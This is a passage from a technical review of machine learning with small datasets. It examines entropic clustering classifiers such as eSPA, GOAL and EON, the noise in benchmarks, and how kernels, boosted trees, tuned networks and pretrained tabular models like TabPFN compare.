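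The first term measures how far examples lie from their cluster centres, weighted by feature. With equal weights, this is the objective of K-means, a standard clustering method. The second term is the negative of the weights' entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is distributed across features. Without this term, all the weight would go to the feature that varies least within clusters. As ε grows, the weights approach equality. The third term penalises clusters that mix classes, and δ sets how strongly the labels shape the clusters.

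In *On Entropic Learning from Noisy Time Series in the Small Data Regime*, Bassetti, Pospíšil and Horenko (2024) combine the terms because reducing the number of features before training, without using the labels, can discard the features that separate the classes. Analysts often reduce features this way, for example by keeping the directions in which the data vary most.

Training repeats four updates, each of which finds the exact minimum for one part while the other three stay fixed:

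1. Each centre becomes the average of the examples in its cluster.
2. Each class probability becomes the share of that class in the cluster.
3. Each feature weight becomes proportional to exp(−bⱼ/ε), where bⱼ is the average squared distance between examples and their centres in feature j.
4. Each example moves to the cluster with the lowest sum of weighted squared distance and −δ log p.

The computation needed for each round grows in proportion to D·K·T, where D is the number of features, as it does for K-means. To classify a new example, the model finds the nearest centre using the feature weights and returns the class probabilities of that cluster.

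### One round on four patients

Suppose there are four patients. Feature 1 separates the ill from the healthy, and feature 2 is noise.

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | healthy |
| B | 1 | 0 | healthy |
| C | 5 | 2 | ill |
| D | 6 | 3 | ill |

Let K = 2 and ε = δ = 1, and start with A, B and C in cluster 1 and D in cluster 2. The centres are then (2, 2) and (6, 3). Cluster 1 is two-thirds healthy and cluster 2 is entirely ill. The average squared distance is 3.5 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, so feature 1 gets a weight of 0.18 and feature 2, the noise feature, gets 0.82.

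In the fourth update, C's weighted squared distance is 1.64 from cluster 1 and 1.00 from cluster 2. The label term adds 1.10 to the total for cluster 1 and nothing to the total for cluster 2, so C moves to cluster 2. The others stay where they are.

In the next round, the centres become (0.5, 2) and (5.5, 2.5), and each cluster contains only one class. The average squared distance falls to 0.25 for feature 1 and is 2.13 for feature 2, so the weights change to 0.87 and 0.13. The objective was 2.28 before C moved, 1.84 just after, and 0.11 once the other parts had adjusted, and nothing changes after that.

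Training fails if it instead starts with A and D in one cluster and B and C in the other. Half the patients in each cluster are then ill, and feature 2 receives 99.7 per cent of the weight. No patient changes cluster, so training stops at once with an objective of 1.32, and the model gives every patient a 50 per cent chance of being ill. This is the kind of poor local optimum that, on the local-optima account, causes the failures of neural networks.

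The units of measurement also affect the weights. Recording feature 1 in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger, which raises its average squared distance in the good solution from 0.25 to 25 and reduces its weight to about one ten-billionth. Rescaling all features to the same range beforehand removes this problem, but the weights still favour features with little spread inside the clusters.

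### The overfitting barrier

Horenko based the main test problem on a finding that the life span of the worm *C. elegans* depends on a joint change in the activity of two genes. In the simulated data, long-lived worms form a cluster in the plane of those two genes, between two clusters of worms with a normal life span. Each of the two genes has the same average in both classes, so testing one gene at a time does not identify them. All the other genes are random noise.

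For each combination of T worms and D genes, Horenko generated 100 datasets, trained each method with various settings on 75 per cent of each dataset, and validated it on the rest. The score was the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

As the number of genes rose, the AUC of two common methods, a support vector machine and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), fell abruptly from near 1 to near 0.5. The boundary between high and low AUC was a straight line, and the LSTM needed at least 13.8 times as many examples as features to keep its AUC near 1. With 600 worms and 50 genes, or 12 worms per gene, the common methods performed at about chance level. eSPA had an AUC close to 1 with only three clusters and identified the two relevant genes. It showed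 no abrupt drop, even with fewer worms than genes.

The figure of 13.8 is for one kind of network, an LSTM, on one problem. LSTMs are designed for sequences, and a list of genes has no natural order. Peleg and Hein's networks told a 0 from a 7 with only one training image for every 49 pixels, but many pixels in those images carry information about the digit. In the worm problem, all the information is in two genes that are useful only in combination, and a network has to find them among the noise.

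Horenko also estimated the time and money needed to work around the barrier. With 80 worms and 500 genes, the LSTM can handle only five genes at a time, and there are 2.5 × 10¹¹ sets of five. Trying them all would take about 1.5 billion seconds of processor time and 7.5 million euros of electricity. An analyst who suspected that two genes mattered would need to try only 124,750 pairs, which would take about 12 minutes at the same 0.006 seconds per run. The estimate is so large because it assumes a search through every set of five, although an analyst searching pairs would have to guess the number of genes, and with only 80 worms some irrelevant pairs would look good by chance.

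The paper also tests eSPA on real data, the activity of 23,730 genes in 301 human brain cells of 11 types. It reports that eSPA classified cells 30 times better than standard bioinformatics tools and seven times better than an LSTM. The clusters were also easy to interpret. Each cell type matched one cluster, except one type of nerve cell, which split into two groups with clearly different gene activity.

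### Rotating the features instead of selecting them

Feature weights help when a few of the original features carry the information. *Gauge-optimal approximate learning for small data classification problems* (Vecchi, Bassetti and colleagues, 2023) introduces a variant called GOAL for cases where the information is spread over many features. GOAL drops the weights and the entropy term. Instead, it finds a small number of perpendicular directions, each a mixture of the original features, and places the cluster centres in the space they span. It learns the directions, clusters and class probabilities together, again with an exact formula for each update.

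On the simulated worms, GOAL had an AUC of about 0.95 with 300 worms and 10 genes, and about 0.7 with 1,000 genes. Many of the other methods did no better than chance with 1,000 genes, but eSPA+ beat GOAL on both problems. Vecchi and colleagues expected this result because the relevant genes have the smallest variance and GOAL has nothing that directs it towards them.

GOAL did better at predicting El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. The dataset had 720 monthly examples and 295,200 features, which were sea temperatures and ocean layer depths at points on a map over four months. For forecasts 24 months ahead, GOAL's AUC was about 0.9, the highest of the methods compared. This score comes from a single train-test split, because the test months had to be separate in time from the training months.

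The most informative comparison used 185 measured profiles of human gene activity. Vecchi and colleagues predicted whether a gene was active based on the other genes, and repeated this for 182 genes with five random splits each.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | 0.910 | 82.8% | 5,154 |
| eSPA | 0.879 | 82.6% | 5,064 |
| Random forest | 0.801 | 79.7% | not given |
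| LSTM | 0.743 | 77.1% | 44,826 |

The entropic models had about 37 parameters for each of the roughly 139 training examples, so they were compact only compared with the LSTM. Their success here therefore cannot be due to having few parameters.

Vecchi and colleagues were surprised by the random forest's poor performance, so they tuned it over a wider range of settings, including forests with very few trees. Its AUC rose from 0.801 to 0.859, which removed about half of its deficit, but its accuracy fell to 72.4 per cent. They did not repeat the search for the LSTM.

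*Towards Generalized Entropic Sparsification for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) lists SPARTAn as the family's method for regression. Bassetti, Pospíšil and Horenko designed another variant, eSPA-Markov, for noisy time series.

### The entropy-optimal network

In 2025, Bassetti and colleagues extended eSPA to several layers in the entropy-optimal network (EON). The input layer gives each example a probability of belonging to each cluster, rather than assigning it to just one. Each later layer multiplies the previous layer's probabilities by a table of conditional probabilities, and the last layer outputs the class probabilities. For example, if a patient has a 75 per cent chance of being in cluster 1 and a 25 per cent chance of being in cluster 2, and 80 per cent of cluster 1 and 20 per cent of cluster 2 are ill, the patient's probability of illness is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

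EON's objective adds up the clustering error, a loss for each layer and an entropy term for each layer. eSPA is the special case with one such layer and no entropy term on the cluster probabilities. EON can also weight individual training examples, and the input weights measure how close a new example is to the training data. Bassetti and colleagues used only one layer in their benchmark comparisons, so these results do not show whether depth helps.

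They began with an easier version of the worm problem that had 600 examples and six features, four of them noise. Each training set had 520 examples, or 87 per feature, so this was not a small-data test. EON was more accurate than the best of a wide range of neural networks and needed 15 parameters, compared with the network's 401. By their count, 13 parameters are enough to state the correct rule. EON used only the two informative features, while the network's decision boundary was uneven because it also depended on the noise.

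Their other two synthetic tests had up to several hundred features. In one, the model has to tell apart bell-shaped clusters arranged in a row, and in the other, randomly tilted rings. Bassetti and colleagues compared EON with neural networks, random forests, boosted trees and TabPFN, a large network trained in advance to make predictions from small tables.

With the row of clusters, EON's accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent as features were added, while the neural networks and tree methods generalised poorly. TabPFN also did well, but it took more than ten times as long as the other methods. With rings in 50 dimensions, every method solved the simple cases. In 300 dimensions, the neural networks failed and the tree methods got worse. TabPFN lost accuracy only in the hardest cases, and EON stayed accurate throughout.

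For these two tests, Bassetti and colleagues tried 1,920 combinations of settings for EON but only 36 layer sizes for the neural networks, and they did not search over weight penalties. A tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

### El Niño with few years of data

Bassetti and colleagues also predicted El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña, as separate yes-or-no tasks. They summarised the ocean data in 200 features, 100 for surface temperature and 100 for how temperature changes with depth. The training data began in 1975 and covered about 8 to 18 years, or roughly 100 to 220 monthly examples. The test data covered 1991 to 2007.

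For forecasts one and three months ahead, EON had a higher AUC than the neural networks and tree methods throughout, and TabPFN also did well. EON's scores stopped improving after 10 to 18 years of data. For longer forecasts, up to about eight months ahead, Bassetti and colleagues trained on data from 1975 to 1990 and found that EON did as well as or better than the other methods. They report the scores only as curves. EON and eSPA+ were the smallest models.

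The size of the advantage is uncertain. When the training data extended past 1991, the researchers shortened the test period, so models trained on more data were also tested on different months. An El Niño lasts for many months, so 17 years of monthly tests contain only a few separate events. The comparison also omits the simplest forecast, that the present phase will continue, which is hard to beat one month ahead.

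For forecasts up to 24 months ahead, Groom (2025), a co-author of the EON paper, combined many eSPA models into an ensemble. Its skill was comparable to that of a well-known collection of forecasts from many research centres, a much tougher baseline than an untuned network. But a small model was not enough to reach that skill. Groom (2026), in *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning*, later compressed the large ensembles into compact models without losing skill, so the compact models depended on the large ones.

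### What the proofs guarantee

Bassetti and colleagues prove that EON's loss never rises during training, because each update finds the best value of one part while the others stay fixed, and keeping the old value is always an option. There is also no step size to choose, and training cannot overshoot.

This does not make the final model a global optimum, and the papers do not guarantee one. Horenko's 2020 proof shows only that eSPA converges to a "(local) minimum". According to the 2025 theorem, the procedure "leads to a solution", but the proof shows only that the loss never rises and that each update has a solution.

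The joint problem is not convex in general. Swapping the names of the two clusters in the patient example gives a second solution with the same objective, 0.11. Halfway between the two solutions, both clusters have the same centre and the same class probabilities, so the model treats all patients alike and the objective is higher. The swap also means that the solution is not unique, as in networks whose hidden units can be swapped.

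The uniqueness result in the 2025 paper covers only the probabilities that an example belongs to each cluster, with the centres, feature weights and class tables fixed. It holds if every entropy weight exceeds a limit that depends on δ and the class tables. For two classes and one layer, the limit is at least 0.98δ. In the worm experiment, δ was at least 0.001 and the entropy weight on the cluster probabilities was at most 0.0000005, so the condition could not hold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one-layer training the labels are known, which makes this update unique for any positive entropy weight. The condition matters when EON classifies a new example.

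Bassetti and colleagues handle local optima by training from several starting points, as users of gradient descent do. For each of the 270 combinations of settings in the worm experiment, they trained EON from ten starting points and kept the best model. That makes 2,700 training runs for each split of the data, though each run takes little compute. Unlike the solution from convex training of ReLU networks, the model they keep can't be proved globally optimal this way.

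### Optimisation, feature selection or the choice of problem

Comparing GOAL with eSPA+ gives good evidence that the gains depend on whether the model's assumptions about the features match the data. Both methods update one part of the model at a time with exact formulas, and both use clusters and class probabilities, so they should perform alike if better optimisation explained the gains. They differ in how they treat features, and this was enough for eSPA+ to do better on the worm data, where two features matter, and for GOAL to do better on the gene-activity profiles.

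In the linear models of Woodworth and colleagues, a bias towards sparse solutions reduces the number of examples needed from about d to about r·log d, where d is the number of features and r is the number that matter. Without this bias, one would expect a method to need examples in proportion to the number of features, as the LSTM did at 13.8 examples per feature. The bias could come from an entropy term, a penalty or gradient descent with small starting weights.

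The worm problem also suits eSPA unusually well. The correct solution uses two features and three compact clusters, and it lies in the directions of smallest variance, which the feature weights tend to favour. The results show that eSPA can find such a pattern, but they give little evidence about its performance on data in which many features each contribute a little.

Sparse linear models, which use only a few features, are an obvious alternative to entropic learning, but the tests do not compare the two fairly. Vecchi and colleagues tested one on the worm and El Niño data. It cannot solve the worm problem from the original genes, because the long-lived worms lie between two groups of normal ones and no weighted sum of genes ranks them above or below the rest. Adding the squares and pairwise products of the genes would supply the missing terms. For 500 genes there are 125,250 of these, but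 if the r·log d rule carries over, the number of examples required would less than double.

Vecchi and colleagues left the sparse linear model out of the gene-activity test, where the comparison would have been most interesting because the data were real. Bassetti and colleagues included no linear model, although flat boundaries separate the row of clusters in their first benchmark.

All these experiments come from Horenko and co-authors, who chose the problems and tuned the competing methods. An outside group could separate the explanations by fixing eSPA's feature weights at 1/D and training it as before. If it then fails at the same point as the other methods, feature selection explains the gain. Training the full eSPA objective by gradient descent, with the same number of starting points, would show how much the exact updates contribute.

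## How the models compare on real small datasets

Benchmarks, which test many methods on many datasets under the same rules, are a better guide to how types of model compare than tests designed by a method's own developers. On small datasets, however, even a careful benchmark gives very noisy results.

### Noise in small test and validation sets

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80 per cent and we test it on 50 examples. The number it gets right varies by chance, and the standard error of the measured accuracy is

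√(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057,

or about 5.7 percentage points. About 95 per cent of such tests would give an accuracy between 69 and 91 per cent. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 test examples.

Testing two models on the same examples helps, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the comparison. If two yes-or-no classifiers disagree on ten of the 50 examples and the first is right about six of those, it leads by 4 percentage points. But when two equally good models disagree on ten examples, one will lead by at least that much about 75 per cent of the time.

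Tuning adds a further problem. Researchers choose settings such as the strength of a penalty by scoring them on a validation set held back from the training data. Suppose we try 25 settings that all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and score each on 50 validation examples. If their errors are independent, the best score averages about 90 per cent. A method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky score. A fair comparison therefore gives every method a similar amount of tuning and measures the result on examples not used in tuning.

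Repeated splits reduce the noise. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) built BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 real datasets with between about 150 and 1.25 million rows. For most datasets, they hold out each third of the rows in turn as the test set. With fewer than 500 training examples, they repeat this 20 times with new random splits, which gives 60 test results. Within each training set, they choose settings by five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times. The repeated procedure gave better test results than a single round of eight-fold cross-validation for every kind of model they tuned.

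Repeating an evaluation on different splits cannot make up for a lack of data. The smallest dataset in BeyondArena records whether 155 hepatitis patients survived. Even if a model's predictions never changed from one split to the next, an accuracy of 80 per cent on 155 patients would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Averaging over datasets helps more. If chance moves one model's lead over another by 5 points on each dataset, it moves the average lead over 90 datasets by only about 0.5 points. A one-point average advantage across a benchmark can therefore be real even if it is undetectable on any single dataset.

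Many earlier comparisons took fewer precautions. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 13 earlier benchmarks and listed nine that always tuned on a single validation set. The tuning budgets ranged from one setting per method to 1,000. In the TabArena benchmark itself, replacing eight-fold cross-validation with a single validation set greatly understated how well every method could perform and favoured methods that already average many models.

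Early stopping also depends on validation data. One eighth of 100 training examples is 12 or 13, and an accuracy of 80 per cent measured on so few has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Both benchmarks reduce this problem by training one network per fold, stopping each when it does best on a different part of the data, and averaging their predictions. Every example then helps to train most of the networks, and the average is steadier than any one network's prediction.

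### Kernels, networks and forests on the UCI datasets

The UCI repository became a standard source of test datasets after Fernández-Delgado and colleagues compared many classifiers on it in 2014. Random forests came first and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel second. In 2018, Olson and colleagues ran the same kind of test with deep networks that had hundreds of parameters per training example. According to *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019), the networks did reasonably well on datasets with as few as dozens of training examples but did not beat random forests, and both methods needed tuning.

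Arora and colleagues then tested the neural tangent kernel on 90 of these datasets. They computed kernels for networks with one to five layers and used them in a soft-margin support vector machine, which tolerates some training errors to keep its weights smaller. They compared it with ordinary networks initialised either with standard random weights or with the scaling that the kernel theory assumes.

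| Classifier | Average accuracy | Datasets where it reached 90% of the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel | 81.95% | 88.9% |
| Random forest | 81.56% | 85.6% |
| Gaussian kernel | 81.03% | 85.6% |
| Network, kernel-theory scaling | 81.02% | 85.6% |
| Network, standard scaling | 80.88% | 81.1% |
| Polynomial kernel | 78.21% | 80.0% |

The first five methods are within 1.1 points of each other. The neural tangent kernel beat the random forest on 42 datasets and lost on 40. Differences were larger on some individual datasets. On balance-scale, where the task is to predict which way a balance tips from two weights and their distances from the centre, the kernel reached 98 per cent accuracy and the forest 84.1 per cent. The answer depends on the product of each weight and its distance, which a decision tree can only approximate because it splits on one feature at a time.

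This experiment bears on the local-optima account because the kernel method and the network start from the same architecture, but only the kernel's training problem is convex. If poor local minima did serious damage on small datasets, the kernel should win by a wide margin. It beat the network with matching scaling by about 0.9 points on average, and the two differed by no more than 5 points on any dataset, while either could differ from a random forest by as much as 20. Arora and colleagues suggest that the kernel's small advantage comes from its stability, since a finite network's predictions vary with its random starting weights. The polynomial kernel also has a convex training problem, and it did worst of all.

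The 0.9-point difference does not measure exactly how much non-convexity hurts performance, because the kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network and the support vector machine minimises a different loss from the networks.

On five datasets with fewer than 200 examples, the neural tangent kernel beat the Gaussian kernel by at least 11 points. Arora and colleagues chose these five because the gaps were large, so chance probably inflated the gaps. Both methods are convex, so any real gap reflects how each kernel measures similarity.

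### Boosted trees and tuned networks

By the early 2020s, the main rival to neural networks on tabular data was gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. The common versions are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared them with networks in 2022, and McElfresh and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2023. According to *MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025), both groups found that boosted trees often did better on smaller datasets, although McElfresh and colleagues found that no method dominated overall.

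Those results have two weaknesses. Both groups tuned on a single validation set, and many of their datasets failed the criteria of Erickson and colleagues, who rejected duplicates, artificial data and tasks that nobody would solve with tabular data. Only 12 of the 47 datasets in the 2022 comparison met these criteria, and only 13 of the 196 in the 2023 comparison.

Lee and colleagues compared 13 models on 196 datasets, 62 of which had fewer than 1,000 examples. They gave every model 100 tuning trials on each of ten folds (three folds for the largest datasets). To average errors across datasets, they rescaled them so that the best model on each split scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The table shows some of the averages.

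| Model | Fewer than 1,000 examples | More than 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer (network with attention between features) | 0.278 | 0.261 |
| XGBoost | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| LightGBM | 0.320 | 0.303 |
| Random forest | 0.327 | 0.536 |
| Plain fully connected network | 0.370 | 0.465 |
| CatBoost | 0.557 | 0.329 |

The FT-Transformer had the lowest average error on small datasets, and most of the models were too close to separate statistically, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. These figures do not support their conclusion, elsewhere in the paper, that boosted trees excel on small datasets. The random forest rose from last of the 13 models on large datasets to seventh on small ones. The benchmark did not include a linear model.

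The rescaling also hides how much the choice of model matters. If the errors on a dataset range from 0.40 to 0.42, a model with an error of 0.41 scores 0.5. If they range from 0.40 to 0.80, a model with an error of 0.60 gets the same score. CatBoost's poor result may come partly from the scoring, because Lee and colleagues tuned classifiers for accuracy but scored them by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In regression, where they used the same measure for tuning and scoring, CatBoost had the lowest average error.

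BeyondArena shows how far tuning can change the ranking. It uses Elo ratings, in which a method rated 400 points above another should win about ten of every eleven comparisons between them. Purucker and colleagues set the rating of XGBoost with default settings to 1,000. They tried 25 random settings for each of the other methods, then also averaged the predictions of several settings. They ran TabICLv2, a pretrained model of the kind described below, without tuning.

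| Method | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (fully connected network) | 1,056 | 1,202 | 1,283 |
| CatBoost | 1,139 | 1,189 | 1,208 |
| LightGBM | 991 | 1,149 | 1,188 |
| Random forest | 875 | 945 | 962 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 792 | 854 | 889 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 1,205 | not tuned | not tuned |

CatBoost beats the network by 83 points with default settings, but the network leads by 75 with tuning and averaging. A researcher who tuned only one of them could have found either model ahead. Erickson and colleagues reported a similar reversal in 2025. CatBoost ranked first among tuned models, but networks overtook it with averaging across several settings.

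Averaging helped the network more than the boosted trees. This fits Arora and colleagues' explanation for the kernel's advantage, because averaging several networks removes some of the variation due to random starting weights. But the averaged networks also differed in their settings and training folds, so the benchmark does not isolate the cause.

Linear models, which are compact and convex, had the lowest ratings. The tuned and averaged linear model still came first on about two of the 142 datasets, compared with about one for the random forest. The ratings cover datasets of all sizes, up to a million training examples, so they probably understate how well a simple model does on the smallest ones.

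Purucker and colleagues compared 27 versions of the methods in pairs. On the 52 datasets with 100 to 1,000 training examples, they found a statistically significant difference in only 46 per cent of pairs. On the 38 datasets with 1,000 to 10,000 examples, they found one in 61 per cent, even though having fewer datasets makes differences harder to detect. On the smallest datasets, then, a benchmark often cannot detect a difference between two reasonable methods.

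Only six of the 142 datasets have fewer examples than features, according to the dimensions that Purucker and colleagues list. Most of the six contain gene activity or protein measurements. For example, one lung cancer dataset has 197 patients and 12,600 features. The benchmarks therefore give little evidence about the setting in which Horenko expected common methods to fail.

### Pretrained models for tables

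Since 2022, a new kind of model has taken the lead on small tables. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs and academic researchers, is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its developers train it once, on a vast number of artificial tables. An analyst then gives it the labelled training rows of a new dataset along with the rows to predict, and it outputs the predictions without any change to its weights. This procedure is called in-context learning.

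Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the latest version, which has 220 million parameters, or 2.2 million per example on a table with 100 training examples. The model does not overfit as an ordinary network might, because its parameters are not adjusted to fit those examples.

The model instead uses a learned prior, a set of expectations about which patterns are likely. Suppose a treatment has worked for both of the two patients who have tried it. A model that only fits these data predicts success for the next patient with certainty. If a network has learned from many artificial tables in which success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, its best prediction is a 75 per cent chance of success. If the rates in those tables had clustered around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 points, its best prediction would be 55 per cent. The patient data are the same in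 both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the artificial tables.

According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the developers of the first TabPFN generated its artificial tables from random cause-and-effect models and from neural networks with random weights. Using random networks resembles Guess and Check, because in both cases the prior gives more weight to functions that such networks tend to compute. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the first version as a single-pass approximation of Bayesian inference, the rule behind the 75 per cent in the example.

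Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), by contrast, think that such models mainly learn to find similar training rows and combine their labels. For *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, they trained models on single real tables, 88 in all, and tested them on 107 other datasets. A model trained only on a table about colleges came close to a random forest with default settings. One trained only on handwritten digits could predict Californian house prices. They argue that the Bayesian account cannot explain these results, because it requires the pretraining tables to cover the kind of task the model will face.

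For classification, TabPFN-3's final step gives each training row a share of attention and adds up the shares for each class. If three patients receive shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third are ill, the predicted probability of illness is 0.7.

In experiments by Shaheen and colleagues, the number of pretraining tasks mattered most. Each task is to predict one column of a table from some of the others, so a table with ten columns yields about 5,000 tasks and one with 20 columns yields more than 10 million. With only five tasks, the models did barely better than guessing, and performance rose as the number of tasks increased to tens of thousands. The number of rows in the pretraining table made little difference.

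On either account, the model learned from other tables how to generalise before it received the small dataset. Its success shows that outside information can substitute for examples, even in a very large model. It does not show what gradient descent does when it trains a network on the small dataset itself, and it does not support the idea that a model needs few parameters to do well with little data.

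### Results by sample size

The developers of pretrained models produced much of the evidence about them. TabArena currently covers 51 datasets with 500 to 100,000 training examples. Prior Labs reports the following Elo ratings on it for September 2026, with a default random forest set at 1,000.

| Method | 500–10,000 training examples (36 datasets) | 10,000–100,000 training examples (15 datasets) |
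|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, not tuned | 1,796 | 2,293 |
| RealMLP, tuned and averaged | 1,455 | 1,608 |
| LightGBM, tuned and averaged | 1,372 | 1,572 |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,349 | 1,600 |
| XGBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,311 | 1,534 |
| RealMLP, default | 1,212 | 1,264 |
| LightGBM, default | 1,158 | 1,260 |

On the smaller datasets, TabPFN-3.5 leads the tuned network by 341 Elo points, so it should win about 88 per cent of their comparisons. Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much. Improvability is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a method's error. TabPFN-3.5 scores 9.0 per cent and the tuned network 15.8 per cent, a much less dramatic difference. TabFM+, which builds on a pretrained model from Google, was also among the top methods on the smaller datasets, with an Elo rating of 1,806.

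The gains on individual datasets can be small. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with boosted trees on medical tables. On a diabetes dataset, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 (with variation of 0.028) and XGBoost scored 0.828 (0.022). On a heart dataset, they scored 0.901 (0.029) and 0.885 (0.041). On two collections of hospital records, MIMIC and eICU, XGBoost was ahead by about 0.03, several times the variation. Halving the depth of TabPFN-3 changed its scores by no more than 0.003 on any of the eight datasets, which suggests that much of its size is unnecessary for these tasks.

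BeyondArena includes smaller datasets, linear models and random forests, but it uses earlier pretrained models. On average, TabICLv2 did best with 100 to 1,000 training examples and TabPFN-2.6 with 1,000 to 10,000. From 10,000 upwards, the tuned and averaged RealMLP came first. Pretrained models became sharply less competitive only above 100,000 examples and on tasks where the test rows came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. In a separate test in *TabICLv2* (2026), that model performed about as well as RealTabPFN-2.5, another pretrained model, on datasets with fewer than 10,000 examples.

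The pretrained models had no tuning advantage in these comparisons, since their rivals were tuned over 25 settings in BeyondArena and up to 200 in TabArena. But developers can use results on public benchmarks to choose between versions of their models. Purucker and colleagues tested this indirectly with 20 new datasets that met TabArena's rules on size and type. Pretrained models dominated on the datasets already in TabArena, but RealMLP beat them on the new ones, while the other methods' ratings stayed stable. Purucker and colleagues attribute the pretrained models' drop to the new datasets, many of which were large or had many features. Familiarity with the old datasets could also have contributed. Several members of the team disclose that they helped develop the pretrained models or RealMLP.

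### Network size and tuning on small image sets

Images allow a cleaner test of dataset size, because researchers can train on small random subsets of a large dataset. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helps SGD on a few dozen images in two-class tasks without weight decay.

Arora and colleagues compared ResNet-34, a standard deep network for images, with a convolutional version of the neural tangent kernel. They trained both on 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images and tested on the full test set.

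| Training images | ResNet-34 | Kernel, 5 layers | Kernel, 14 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.1% | 15.3% |
| 40 | 19.5% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 160 | 28.3% | 29.6% | 30.5% |
| 320 | 33.2% | 35.3% | 36.6% |
| 640 | 41.7% | 41.2% | 42.6% |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 47.2% | 48.9% |

The 14-layer kernel beat the network by at most 3.4 points with up to 640 images, and the network caught up at 1,280. On the full dataset, infinitely wide networks have an error 6 to 8 points higher than ordinary ones, probably because ordinary networks learn new features from the images, which helps only when there are enough of them. Deeper kernels did slightly better than shallow ones at every size. With ten images, results varied by about 2 points between random subsets, much more than the gap between kernel and network.

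Arora and colleagues also tried the kernel on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. On a standard test with few labelled images, the kernel consistently beat the linear classifier that researchers usually train on such features. Here too, a convex method learned from the small dataset, using features that a large network had learned from other data.

In *Small Data, Big Decisions*, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) varied the size of the training set over several orders of magnitude for many networks. Over-parameterised networks tended to keep their ranking as the training set shrank, so a large network that beat a smaller one on the full dataset usually beat it on a small subset too. They compared the networks' log loss after tuning a single number on held-out examples to correct for overconfidence. Without this correction, a large network can look badly overfitted even when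 most of its predicted classes are right.

In *A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data*, Brigato and Iocchi (2020) found less support for large networks when training on a few images per class from CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets. Without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, simple convolutional networks matched or outperformed larger modern ones. Ordinary augmentation raised accuracy substantially. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also remained useful.

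Training settings may matter more than network size. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) compared an ordinary network with eight methods designed for small image sets, tuning every method on each of six datasets, which included medical and satellite images. The ordinary network, with only its learning rate, weight decay and batch size tuned on a separate validation set, beat seven of the eight methods and came close to the other. Earlier studies had often compared a new method with an untuned network, so part of the reported gains came from the weak baseline.

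Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023) later combined a larger network with longer training and tuned the learning rate and weight decay together. They trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class, and reached 66.5 per cent accuracy on a test set with duplicates of training images removed. The ResNet-34 of Arora and colleagues reached 41.7 per cent with 640 images. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but this difference of about 25 points is far wider than the largest gap between the convex kernel and the ResNet-34, which was 3.4 points.
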